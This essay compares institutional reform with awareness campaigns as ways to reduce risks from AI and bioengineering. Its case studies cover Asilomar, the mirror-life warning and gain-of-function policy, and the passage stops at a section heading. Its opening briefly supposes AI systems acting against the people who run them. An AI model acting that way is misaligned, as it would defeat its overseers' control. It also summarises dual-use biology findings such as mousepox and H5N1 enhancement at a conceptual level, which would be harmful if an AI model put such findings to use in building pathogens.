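# Institutional reform and awareness work as ways to reduce risks from AI and bioengineering

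## The two approaches and how to tell whether they worked

Artificial intelligence and bioengineering could both do harm on a scale few other technologies can match. Bioengineering, the deliberate alteration of living things and their genes, might produce a pathogen worse than any in nature. Powerful AI systems might help someone make such a pathogen, concentrate power among a few people, or act against the wishes of the people who run them. A fairly small number of companies, research funders, and the governments that regulate them make most of the decisions that affect these risks. People who want to reduce the risks can try to change these organisations or convince others that the danger is real.

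The first approach, institutional reform, means changing the rules, powers, incentives or competence of an organisation that makes decisions about a technology. An AI example is California's SB 53, a September 2025 law. It requires frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers and report catastrophic incidents, according to *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A biology example is the dispute that began in 2011, when a Dutch laboratory reported that it had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. The dispute ended with new policies for vetting such research before anyone funds it, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018).

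The second approach is awareness work, meaning advocacy or education that aims to change what people believe about a risk or how much they care about it. In AI, the AI Policy Network talks to members of Congress about the loss of human control over AI systems. An awkward example from biology is a 2001 paper by Australian researchers who were working on mouse control. They had added a single gene to the mousepox virus and found that it now killed vaccinated mice. Publishing the result looked dangerous because mousepox is a relative of smallpox. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because the paper would warn other scientists, who might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without seeing what could follow.

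### Whom each approach tries to change

Moss, Clayton and Green set out to organise work on institutional decision-making within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They define a key institution as a centrally managed body that can allocate very large funds or set rules and norms for many people, which covers companies, funders and agencies. They left open whether legislatures belong, since nobody manages a parliament centrally. Legislatures have to be included here because their statutes bind everyone else, though reformers more often work through a legislature than change the legislature itself. After the anthrax letters of 2001, for instance, the US Congress passed two acts that tightened control over dangerous biological agents in laboratories, while Congress itself worked much as before. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*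 lists changes to the requirements for registering, moving, storing and using the agents, and to the rules on who could lawfully have them.

Awareness work can address experts, officials, or the public. Experts can change how they do their research, and officials can change policy. The public can do neither directly, but it can punish officials and companies that ignore it.

Institutional reform and awareness work can each be pursued through an inside game or an outside game. The inside game seeks change from within institutions or through private access to them, and the outside game seeks it through public pressure. For example, someone who briefs a minister in private about engineered pandemics is doing awareness work by inside means, while a crowd that demands a new regulator is seeking institutional reform by outside means.

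In such cases, an effort counts as awareness work if it first changes what people think, and as reform if it first changes a rule. Private briefings and marches for a regulator are awareness work, while the statute that creates the regulator is reform, as are the drafting and bargaining that produced it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, does awareness work when it publishes scores for AI companies' safety practices, even though the companies are the target. Teaching civil servants that a risk exists is also awareness work, but hiring people who can evaluate an AI model is reform. A letter urging scientists to stop a kind of experiment is awareness work, but if the scientists then agree among themselves to stop, they have changed a rule. This is reform by self-governance, in which scientists or firms agree on restraints with little government involvement.

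Some efforts will still not fit under just one approach. A lawyer's brief to a court, for example, tries both to persuade a judge and to change a company's legal duties. When these aims can't be separated, it is better to count the effort under both approaches.

### Competence and aims

Reform itself contains two quite different projects. One makes an institution better at getting what it wants. The other changes what it wants.

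Moss and colleagues include both in their definition of improving institutional decisions. They also use decision professionals' list of six things that make a decision good: a clear frame for the choice, defined goals and values, a decent set of options, relevant information, sound reasoning, and a commitment to carry the decision out. Five of these are mostly matters of skill, but defining goals and values is partly about aims, so the two projects overlap somewhat even in the technical literature.

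It still matters a great deal, for a reason that a rough formula brings out:

good done = aims × competence × power

Suppose an institution's score is the product of its aims, from −1 (thoroughly harmful) to 1 (fully in line with the public good), its competence, from 0 to 1, and its power, fixed here at 1. A secret biological weapons programme with aims of −0.5 and competence of 0.4 scores −0.2. If better managers, forecasts and record-keeping double its competence to 0.8, it scores −0.4, so better decision-making has doubled the harm. If the same laboratory had instead turned to vaccines, with aims of 0.5 and its original competence, it would score 0.2. The numbers are invented, but as long as competence and power are above zero, changing the aims from harmful to beneficial makes the score positive.

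People who would rather improve competence everywhere and leave aims alone can defend that choice in several ways. One argument is that most institutions exist to benefit somebody and few set out to do damage, so the average institution probably does more good when it works better. That seems right, but averages are a poor guide when a handful of organisations could do enormous harm, which is the worry with AI and bioengineering. A second argument is that clear thinking improves aims, since an agency that forecasts well may notice a catastrophe it had been ignoring. But a skilled organisation can also pursue a bad goal skilfully. A stronger argument is that new decision tools tend to spread through professional networks, so well-meaning groups will get them first if they belong to those networks. How far that holds is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from tool to tool.

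Giving a group better aims can also backfire, though less often. If a campaign group is so inept that it turns people against whatever it supports, persuading it to care about a more important cause would only harm that cause. To describe such a group, the formula would have to allow negative values for competence.

A separate dispute is whether to improve institutions in general or only those that handle a particular risk, and much of it depends on estimates of cost-effectiveness. The distinction between competence and aims applies to both kinds of reform.

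### Where the chains break

For awareness work to succeed, someone must hear a message, believe it, give the matter priority over their other work, and then make a decision they would not otherwise have made. If all of this happens, it produces political will, which is the readiness of people in power to accept the downsides of acting.

Awareness work can fail early, since people don't like to think about their own deaths and tend to push such messages away. Its later weakness is better documented. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of research mostly on the United States, divides the making of a law into agenda-setting, content, passage and implementation. Protest has the most influence on agenda-setting. After that, the things that help a movement gather supporters often become a problem for it.

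American climate policy shows that a campaign can convince many people without getting a decision. Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt describe in the Stanford Social Innovation Review how campaigners pushed for more than a decade for cap and trade, a scheme that limits total emissions and lets firms trade permits. The campaigners had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a united front of well-funded environmental groups and substantial support from large businesses, but the legislation never reached the Senate floor. Health-care reform passed in 2010 after a comparable effort. Although its advocates had worked out the policy well in advance and spent years in talks with interest groups that could have blocked it, Teles and Schmitt think the difference between the two outcomes may have been mostly luck.

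Even officials who fully accept a danger may fail to act on it. The measures needed may take longer than the time available. Some officials will decide that the technology's large benefits justify the risk. Others would act if their rivals did, but can't trust them to.

Reform works through a different series of steps. Legislators or managers adopt a rule, an organisation finds staff who can apply it, the staff enforce it, and the people it covers change their behaviour. The middle steps depend on institutional capacity, meaning the legal powers, expertise, staff and procedures that let an organisation act well once it wants to. For example, a law may require companies to file safety reports, but someone has to read them and know enough to recognise a bad one.

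A rule's wording can leave gaps. SB 53's sponsors dropped a requirement for third-party audits to help the bill advance, according to 80,000 Hours. In biology, Lewis and colleagues cite US policy on dual-use research, meaning research that can serve both protection and attack. In 2018, they wrote that the policy covered only work that involved one of seven listed types of experiment and also used an organism from a subset of an official list. Dangerous work that met only one of these conditions was not covered.

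Enforcement is probably the link that deserves most suspicion. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements by European industry. The threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves, an effect political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy. Once the firms had headed off the law, the threat faded, and control over their commitments was weak. The evidence comes from two industrial sectors, neither close to AI, so it can't establish a general rate of failure. The threat also doesn't always work. In European intermodal transport, where goods travel by a mix of road, rail and water, the European Commission's threat to tighten the rules led self-regulation to collapse, and the process ended with looser rules than before.

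The chains also reinforce each other, because an institution can strengthen the movement that demanded it. Amenta and colleagues note that when Congress outlawed employment discrimination, it created a commission to handle the issue, and the commission gave the American civil rights movement new resources and legitimacy.

### Credit, timing and harm

Suppose a bill has a 50 per cent chance of passing, a campaign raises that to 60 per cent, and the bill passes. The campaign's counterfactual effect, or the change from what would have happened without it, is a tenth of a law, though its leaders will be tempted to claim credit for the whole law. The same discount applies to reform, since a new rule may require something a company was about to do anyway.

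Neglectedness, or how little effort a line of work already gets, affects how much difference more work is likely to make. The idea is that the first competent lobbyist on an issue adds more than the fiftieth. 80,000 Hours reports that when leaders in AI safety were asked which part of their field had the fewest resources relative to its importance, they picked advocacy. This is the opinion of people inside the field, and it isn't evidence of whether more advocacy would work.

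A risk awareness moment is the point after which the relevant audience is so concerned that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. A book or an accident with an AI system could cause one. The relevant audience depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies might require only the companies' leaders to be alarmed, while national regulation requires alarm among people in government and perhaps voters. Timing also matters, because some audiences may reach this point too late to do much, or never reach it.

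Two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum question whether a small disaster would persuade people, as many campaigners hope. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people can now reframe or dismiss an event that might once have united a country, or lose sight of it among other information. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* concludes that campaigners should build support before a disaster, through petitions, volunteers and many tiring conversations. Both are arguments rather than studies, but the second's advice would be sensible even if the first were wrong.

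Work on an issue can also backfire, meaning that it lowers the chance of achieving its own aim, for instance by making the issue partisan. AI may still become partisan. In a Washington Post poll that 80,000 Hours cites, 51 per cent of voters trusted neither US party on AI, while 19 per cent trusted the Democrats and 18 per cent the Republicans. Quiet work can also backfire. American doctors spent decades building support within their profession for standards that compare the effectiveness of treatments. There was no public campaign alongside this work, and opponents successfully rebranded the idea as "death panels".

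The last kind of harm comes from what *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Even published information can be hazardous, because drawing attention to one method among many can save an attacker the search. Lewis and colleagues give two cases in which a warning seems to have drawn attention to biological weapons: the Geneva protocols' public rejection of them suggested to Japan that Western powers thought them useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme.

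Withholding information also carries risks. In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new botulinum toxin that no antitoxin could stop. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Secrecy had restricted the research that could have corrected that claim sooner.

### Four questions for each case

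The two chains suggest what to ask of any particular effort:

1. Who changed their mind?
2. Which institution changed?
3. Did conduct change?
4. Did the change last?

An episode at Google shows why all four questions are needed. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military targeting, and 80,000 Hours credits the letter with halting that work. It is unclear whether any executive changed their mind; skilled AI staff are scarce, and management may just have feared losing them. The company's policy and conduct both changed, so someone who stopped at the third question would call this a clear success. But Google has more recently announced full cooperation with the US government on the use of its models for "all lawful purposes".

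The fourth question can take years to answer. Teles and Schmitt contrast airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition, with the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which seemed momentous but was gradually undone over the years. Several of the AI laws and company policies now in force are too new for anyone to tell whether they will last.

A deeper problem with learning from cases is that the well-documented ones are few and famous, and people chose them after they knew how things ended. Amenta and colleagues find the same fault in research on social movements, which consists mainly of case studies of the largest movements and typically concludes that they had influence, without settling whether movements in general do. The sociologist Gamson avoided some of this problem by comparing a random sample of American movement organisations, but seven cases from two technologies don't allow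 a similar comparison.

The best-known cases also overrepresent public campaigns. A march leaves photographs, while a memo to one official leaves almost no trace, so both good and bad private work go unseen. When a law passes, several groups usually claim to have been decisive. Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on trained judgement and close knowledge of the politics. Another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review treats their view as one side of a continuing debate about whether advocacy could be evaluated with more objective evidence. On either view, a handful of well-known cases can show how a message or a rule came to change what people did, but not how often this happens.

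## Scientists' own warnings: recombinant DNA in 1975 and mirror life in 2024

In the 1970s and again in the 2020s, biologists publicly asked their colleagues to stop a promising line of research before it had hurt anyone. The first warning was about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The second was about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Some of the people behind each warning had planned to do the work themselves, so it was hard to dismiss them as outsiders who disliked science.

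### A moratorium that nobody could enforce

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected because he feared that gut bacteria with cancer genes might infect laboratory workers and then spread to the public. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that Berg was annoyed and sceptical, but talked to colleagues and then put the experiment on hold.

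Other possible hazards included drug-resistant microbes and new plant diseases. Nobody had a good way to estimate how likely these hazards were. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that recombinant organisms would compete poorly with natural ones and so posed no risk to the public. Mutant organisms are usually feeble, which gave his argument some support. But the new methods could move genes between organisms that, as far as anyone then knew, never exchanged them in nature, so experience with natural microbes might have been a poor guide.

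In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there were excited and worried, and voted to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll wrote the letter and made it public. In response, the Academy formed a committee under Berg, which published its own letter in July 1974 calling for a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Everyone observed the moratorium, including scientists who thought it was a mistake.

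The 1973 letter was awareness work aimed at experts, and the moratorium was reform by self-governance. The moratorium worked quickly and needed no law, but the conditions were easy. It held up only three types of experiment, a list the committee had kept short partly so that other scientists would accept it, and it lasted only about seven months, until a conference that might lift it. Scientists who accept a short delay might not be willing to give up valuable research permanently.

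### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. Scientists came from around the world, along with some lawyers, officials and reporters. They had to decide whether the research could resume and, if so, how.

The scientists recommended stricter containment for experiments that looked riskier. They set out four levels of precaution, plus a class of experiments that they said nobody should do yet. Some precautions were physical, such as laboratory equipment and procedures that keep microbes in. Others were biological, with scientists using weakened strains of *E. coli* that were supposed to die outside the laboratory.

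The organisers doubted until the end that the participants would agree on anything. On the last night Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked to speak, explained that scientists and their institutions might be sued if the research harmed someone. His talk frightened people, and observers think it helped produce the next day's recommendations. Many participants also wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them, which is an example of the shadow of hierarchy.

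The conference had no authority to enforce the precautions, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research in the United States, made them a condition of its grants in its 1976 guidelines. NIH also created a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. Companies didn't depend on NIH grants, and many people expected them to ignore the guidelines. But according to Grace, companies followed the guidelines more strictly than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

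The public first had a real say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976, when Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, the city council held hearings on the work. It imposed its own ban, then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond the NIH's, and the city put these into an ordinance in 1977. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance applied to everyone doing this research in the city, whoever funded it.

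The NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as scientists learned that recombinant organisms were fairly safe. By 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on the research. The people who wrote them had expected to loosen them as evidence came in, so the change was not the bad sign that a weakened safety rule usually is. They had preferred guidelines to a law partly because guidelines are easier to change. Congress considered stricter measures, but Berg believes that interest in a ban declined once the technology looked commercially valuable.

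The feared organisms turned out to be close to harmless, so nobody can say how many disasters Asilomar prevented. Grace instead asks how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger, and her answer is fairly discouraging. The weakened *E. coli* survived better than scientists had believed. If organisms escape once a month, procedures that halve the chance of escape would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches. But if the first escape would devastate civilisation, the same procedures would delay it by only about a month.

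Asilomar did have effects that did not depend on whether the danger was real. The field had grown quickly and attracted researchers with no training in handling microbes, who had to learn because of the conference. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thinks there was also a downside, because worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural pathogens, which he still considers more promising as weapons.

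### The complaint about who was in the room

Critics of Asilomar object to its agenda and its choice of participants. The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complains that participants assessed the experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial and other non-academic uses. Other critics say the organisers left out experts in health and environmental science who might have been less keen for the research to continue.

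Some evidence supports the suspicion of bias. Berg, Singer and James Watson noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had raised the first objection, said he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. The organisers also declined to publish a dissenting working group's view at length. Krimsky suspects they feared that visible disagreement would encourage outsiders to take control.

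Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. Others later tried a similar process for stem-cell research, but it failed because that dispute wasn't scientific. Berg adds that reporters made up a large minority of the participants, which stopped Asilomar from looking like a secret meeting that imposed its conclusions on everyone else.

This is a good defence of the narrow agenda, because a four-level containment scheme was hard enough to agree on without also settling the ethics of altering human beings. It is a much weaker defence of the choice of participants. Whether a gut bacterium can spread through a city is a scientific question, but Grace thinks the participants probably lacked some of the expertise needed to answer it, such as infectious disease epidemiology. The example of Cambridge's board also suggests that people with no stake in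 the research could reach a workable decision about it.

### Six cases of self-governance

Asilomar is the best-known example of scientists restraining themselves, so it is a poor guide to how often they do. In 2021 Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, looked for others that resembled AI development. He gathered 20 leads, spent one or two hours on each, and gave each a rating of 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it involved a technology. He counted the first and last criteria double:

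score = (2 × private + 2 × technology + harm to others) ÷ 5

An effort that rated 5 for private leadership, 5 for technology and 3 for harm to others would score 4.6. Seven efforts seemed similar enough to AI, and Loke dropped one for lack of information. The remaining six include attempts by biology journals to restrict dangerous papers, efforts in nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and the codes DNA synthesis firms use to screen orders. He judged the two most successful to be Asilomar and a campaign by physicists to keep nuclear results from Germany. Leo Szilard urged his fellow physicists to do this in 1939 and 1940, and he succeeded once the National Academy of Sciences and the journals began to screen papers and withhold sensitive ones. After the Second World War, the US government wrote this restraint into law.

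Loke found five factors that seemed to make self-governance more likely:

- The risk is salient, meaning that recent events have made it seem plausible.
- The government might step in if private actors do nothing.
- The field or industry is small.
- Gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, support the effort.
- So do scientists with strong credentials.

The most successful efforts had all or nearly all of these to a high degree. Szilard's effort is a partial exception, because he seems to have faced no threat of regulation. Support from eminent scientists doesn't have to be unanimous, since Watson and other famous biologists criticised Asilomar.

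Loke acknowledges that his comparison is weak evidence. His ratings were subjective, he had only six cases, many of them came from biotechnology, and he distrusted his own ability to infer causes from historical stories. The six cases also include only efforts that somebody began. Comparing them may show why some succeeded, but learning what makes scientists start such an effort would also require cases in which they could have started one and didn't.

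He also suggests that, because salience matters, people worried about AI could connect its long-term dangers to present concerns such as privacy and biased algorithms, and prepare for events that might serve as alarms. But the importance of salience doesn't show how best to raise it. People could instead argue directly for the extreme danger. This may be harder, but any restraint it produced would be better aimed at that danger. The successful cases involved fears of a Nazi atomic bomb and cancer-causing bacteria, which were much more dramatic than concerns about privacy, so if anything they favour emphasising the dramatic risk. Mirror life is a recent test of the direct approach.

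### Why biologists fear mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one. Its amino acids, for instance, are almost all left-handed, and its sugars are right-handed. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) doesn't treat these molecules as a focus of concern.

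Mirror life would be an organism made entirely of mirror-image molecules and able to reproduce. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to flip at the same time. Someone would have to build it, and a bacterium is the most plausible first candidate.

Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules may not fit the body's receptors, much as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. Most antibiotics may also fail against it for the same reason, as may the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check in nature. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply inside people, animals and plants with little resistance, and spread through soil or water. Doctors might develop new drugs and vaccines for humans, but WHO thinks it would probably be impossible to protect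 every affected species.

There are reasons to doubt the danger. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because fewer nutrients would suit it. But in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, Deepa Agashe, a microbiologist in India, points to bacteria that live on light. They build their own food from simple ingredients such as carbon dioxide, which has no left- or right-handed form, so a mirror version might not lack food. British scientific advisers have also said that the reversed structure that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"). Nobody can test any of this on a mirror bacterium because none exists.

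### The 2024 warning and the response

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published an analysis of these risks in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger isn't extraordinary. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) quotes their recommendation that research with this goal "not be permitted" and that funders declare they won't support it. They would allow research on mirror molecules to continue.

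When the paper came out, JCVI, an American genomics institute, noted that several of the paper's authors had previously had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. Synthetic biologists lost their enthusiasm as they talked to scientists in other fields, and the group came to include specialists in immunology and ecology, the kind of breadth that Asilomar's critics had wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities in 2019, five years before the warning, for work towards building and safely deploying mirror cells.

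The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several funders in the United States have since said they won't fund research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they support should avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. BBC Science Focus reports no known group actively trying to create a mirror organism. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the RAND research institute, notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell.

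So researchers' conduct does seem to have changed, but they gave up less than biologists did in 1974. Most estimates put mirror life at least a decade away, whereas the biologists in 1974 stopped experiments they could already do. Restraint will be harder if the components of mirror life become easy to make.

International bodies have mostly given advice. *Mirror Life*, a brief first published in 2025 by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposes a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. In February 2026, WHO said it was following the science and taking part in discussions. *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, an October 2026 brief from the EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism, urges policymakers to discuss stopping points now. An international group described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* set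 out to write recommendations for governments and scientific institutions. Its four chairs include the presidents of the European Research Council and of a large research institute in Shenzhen, though all four serve in a personal capacity.

Much of the disagreement is about where research should stop. Some scientists want to prohibit mirror ribosomes, the molecular machines that would build mirror proteins. Slides posted by the National Academies, the American scientific academies, oppose funding for any key enabling technology, which would affect more researchers than the original recommendation did. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva foundation, preferred a few narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks. Some speakers at a workshop, whose proceedings the National Academies published in 2026, thought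 it premature to choose safeguards while experts still disagreed about the size of the risk. The workshop didn't try to reach a consensus.

The number of institutions involved makes the response look more independent than it is. The scientists who issued the warning have been organising meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund also asked the National Academies to hold their workshop, and it provides the secretariat for the Carnegie group. This is a normal and skilful way to run a campaign. But several of these institutions took up the subject because the people behind the warning asked them to, so their involvement isn't independent confirmation that the danger is real.

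### The one binding rule

The clearest binding measure is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven ways. Mirror life appears only in the footnotes, which include the creation of mirror organisms in this prohibition. The policy would therefore rule out grants like those of 2019.

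Enforcement is much more detailed than in 1976. Researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work falls under the ban, and their institutions must certify the application. An independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work isn't covered. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

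The policy still has large gaps. It doesn't prohibit privately funded research, and according to one of its footnotes, stopping all the dangerous work would require further legislation. It generally allows purely computational research, so someone could design parts of a mirror organism on a computer. The ban names mirror organisms but not components such as mirror ribosomes. A ribosome project might still count as research that could lead to a mirror organism, in which case the independent body would have to review it before an agency could fund it.

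The rules also depended on guidance that agencies had yet to write. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to write it. Until its own requirements were in place, the NIH kept on hold the projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous.

The warning deserves credit for only a small part of this policy, the footnotes on mirror life. Few officials would have thought to add a hypothetical organism without the 2024 paper. The rest of the policy would probably exist without the warning, because it carries out an executive order on a broader and older dispute about pathogen research, which had already led to pauses in research. However, infectious disease experts object that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, as Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function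 Policy* (2026) reports. If a later administration replaces the policy for that reason, the ban on funding mirror life could disappear with it.

No comparable policy seems to exist outside the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention would presumably cover a mirror bacterium created as a weapon, but not one created out of scientific curiosity. Eleven days after the American policy appeared, Kalra and colleagues were still urging the United States to start work on legislation and treaties.

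### Publishing a danger that doesn't exist yet

The 2024 warning publicized a possible catastrophe that few people had considered. This is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, since it could give someone the idea of making mirror life. Kalra and colleagues think some actors might pursue mirror life because they believe they could control it as a weapon, and others because they reject the scientific concerns.

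The first argument for publishing the warning is that it had to reach the people closest to making a mirror cell, who were working openly on public grants and meant no harm. It would have been hard to reach them all in secret, or to reach the funders who might support their successors. Those who issued the warning also wanted critics to read and test their analysis. Kalra and colleagues go further and call secrecy infeasible, because the materials and skills are available around the world. They add that secrecy could make rival governments suspicious of each other.

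It also helps that the mirror life warning came early. When the Australian researchers published their mousepox result in 2001, another laboratory could have repeated the change to a single gene. Nobody can act on the mirror life paper in that way, because making mirror bacteria would take years of work and a great deal of money. Mirror bacteria are also less tempting as a weapon than they sound, since a bacterium that infects everyone would harm its makers too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage.

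Publishing looks right on balance, but the benefits come before the risks. The paper has already persuaded scientists and funders. If the technology becomes cheap, people with worse intentions will still be able to read the paper, and nobody will be able to withdraw it. Publishing gave governments time to act, and whether it was worth the risk depends partly on whether they use that time.

Some critics think the warning is a distraction. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes people who think it gives scientists a convenient way to appear responsible while avoiding current arguments about the origin of COVID-19 and the regulation of pathogen research. Some signatories may have that motive, but it wouldn't change the risk. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist quoted in the same article, expects mirror organisms in five years rather than decades.

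### What a funder can and can't enforce

In 1976 the NIH paid for most American research in the field, and its grant conditions turned the scientists' agreement into a lasting rule. The agreement and the grant conditions would each have achieved less alone. The moratorium held without the NIH, but it lasted only a few months and covered only a few experiments. The NIH took its rules from the scientists, and it might have acted much later, or differently, if they hadn't raised the alarm.

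Mirror life now has a funder of this kind in the United States, but preventing it requires wider compliance than the rules that followed Asilomar. The NIH guidelines could do some good even if a few laboratories ignored them, whereas a single success in creating mirror life, anywhere, might be enough for a catastrophe.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a national ban compares with a scientific warning. Suppose ten funders around the world each have an independent 5 per cent chance of successfully funding the creation of a mirror organism over twenty years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If three of the ten are American and a US ban stops them completely, the chance falls to about 30 per cent. If there is no ban but the warning makes all ten more cautious, so that each has a 2 per cent chance, the total falls to about 18 per cent.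 With both, it is about 13 per cent.

So awareness work could matter more here than a strict national rule, because scientific arguments can influence research abroad, where one country's grant conditions mostly don't apply. But the calculation assumes that the warning persuades every funder equally. If one funder rejects it, that funder's risk stays at 5 per cent, and only a rule that binds that funder would help. For this reason, Kalra and colleagues put cooperation with other scientific powers, especially China, first in their strategy. Both China and the EU have expressed interest in mirror life research, but the Congressional Research Service couldn't verify how much either had spent on it.

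## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous: warnings, pauses and review boards, 2011 to 2026

The American policy that stops federal funding for mirror life is mostly about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus, bacterium or toxin so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. The White House wrote the policy in response to a fifteen-year dispute over this research. Since 2011, flu researchers have voluntarily stopped such work once, and the US government has paused funding for it twice.

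### What the experiments are for

Scientists do this research to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures before an outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, would rather the government spend money on safer facilities and better training than prohibit the research.

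Critics fear a laboratory accident. The molecular biologist Alina Chan described this risk in a New York Times essay, which The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research* quotes. She cites a review that found roughly 300 cases between 2000 and 2021 of laboratory workers catching the pathogens they studied. The true number is probably higher, because reporting is voluntary. At least 53 laboratories in 22 countries now work at the highest level of containment, up from at least 13 in 1999. Nobody has shown that any of these infections started a pandemic, but a similar infection with an enhanced virus could be far worse.

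Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, accepts the case for studying dangerous viruses found in nature. When a hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, earlier research allowed scientists to reassure people that it passes between humans only with difficulty. He objects to making viruses more dangerous, and challenges defenders of that work to name one diagnostic, drug or vaccine that came from it. The challenge is fair, but part of the claimed benefit is foresight, which is hard to trace to any one product.

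A small calculation shows where the two sides part:

expected deaths per year = chance of starting a pandemic × deaths if it happens

Suppose, as an invented example, that a pandemic from an enhanced virus would kill ten million people. If a project has a one in a million chance of starting one each year, it causes ten expected deaths a year, and a modest contribution to vaccines might justify that risk. At one in ten thousand, the figure is 1,000 expected deaths a year, which very few projects could justify. Nobody can measure the real chance directly, so people who agree about the value of vaccines can still disagree completely about the research.

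### The flu researchers' pause

The dispute began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Press coverage drew public attention to the work. The US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the two papers leave out the details needed to repeat it. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favored publishing the papers in full, and the board reversed its advice the next month.

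In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment. They resumed a year later. In February 2013 the US government released two documents with new policies for research on certain pathogens, including H5N1, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

Criticism and bad publicity were enough to bring about a pause and some new rules, even without an accident. The researchers gave up less than it might seem, because they already had their results and chose when to stop and when to start again. Like the moratorium before Asilomar, the pause gave others time to write rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, spent the following decade pressing for tighter rules, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) recount in the New York Times.

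### Accidents and a campaign in 2014

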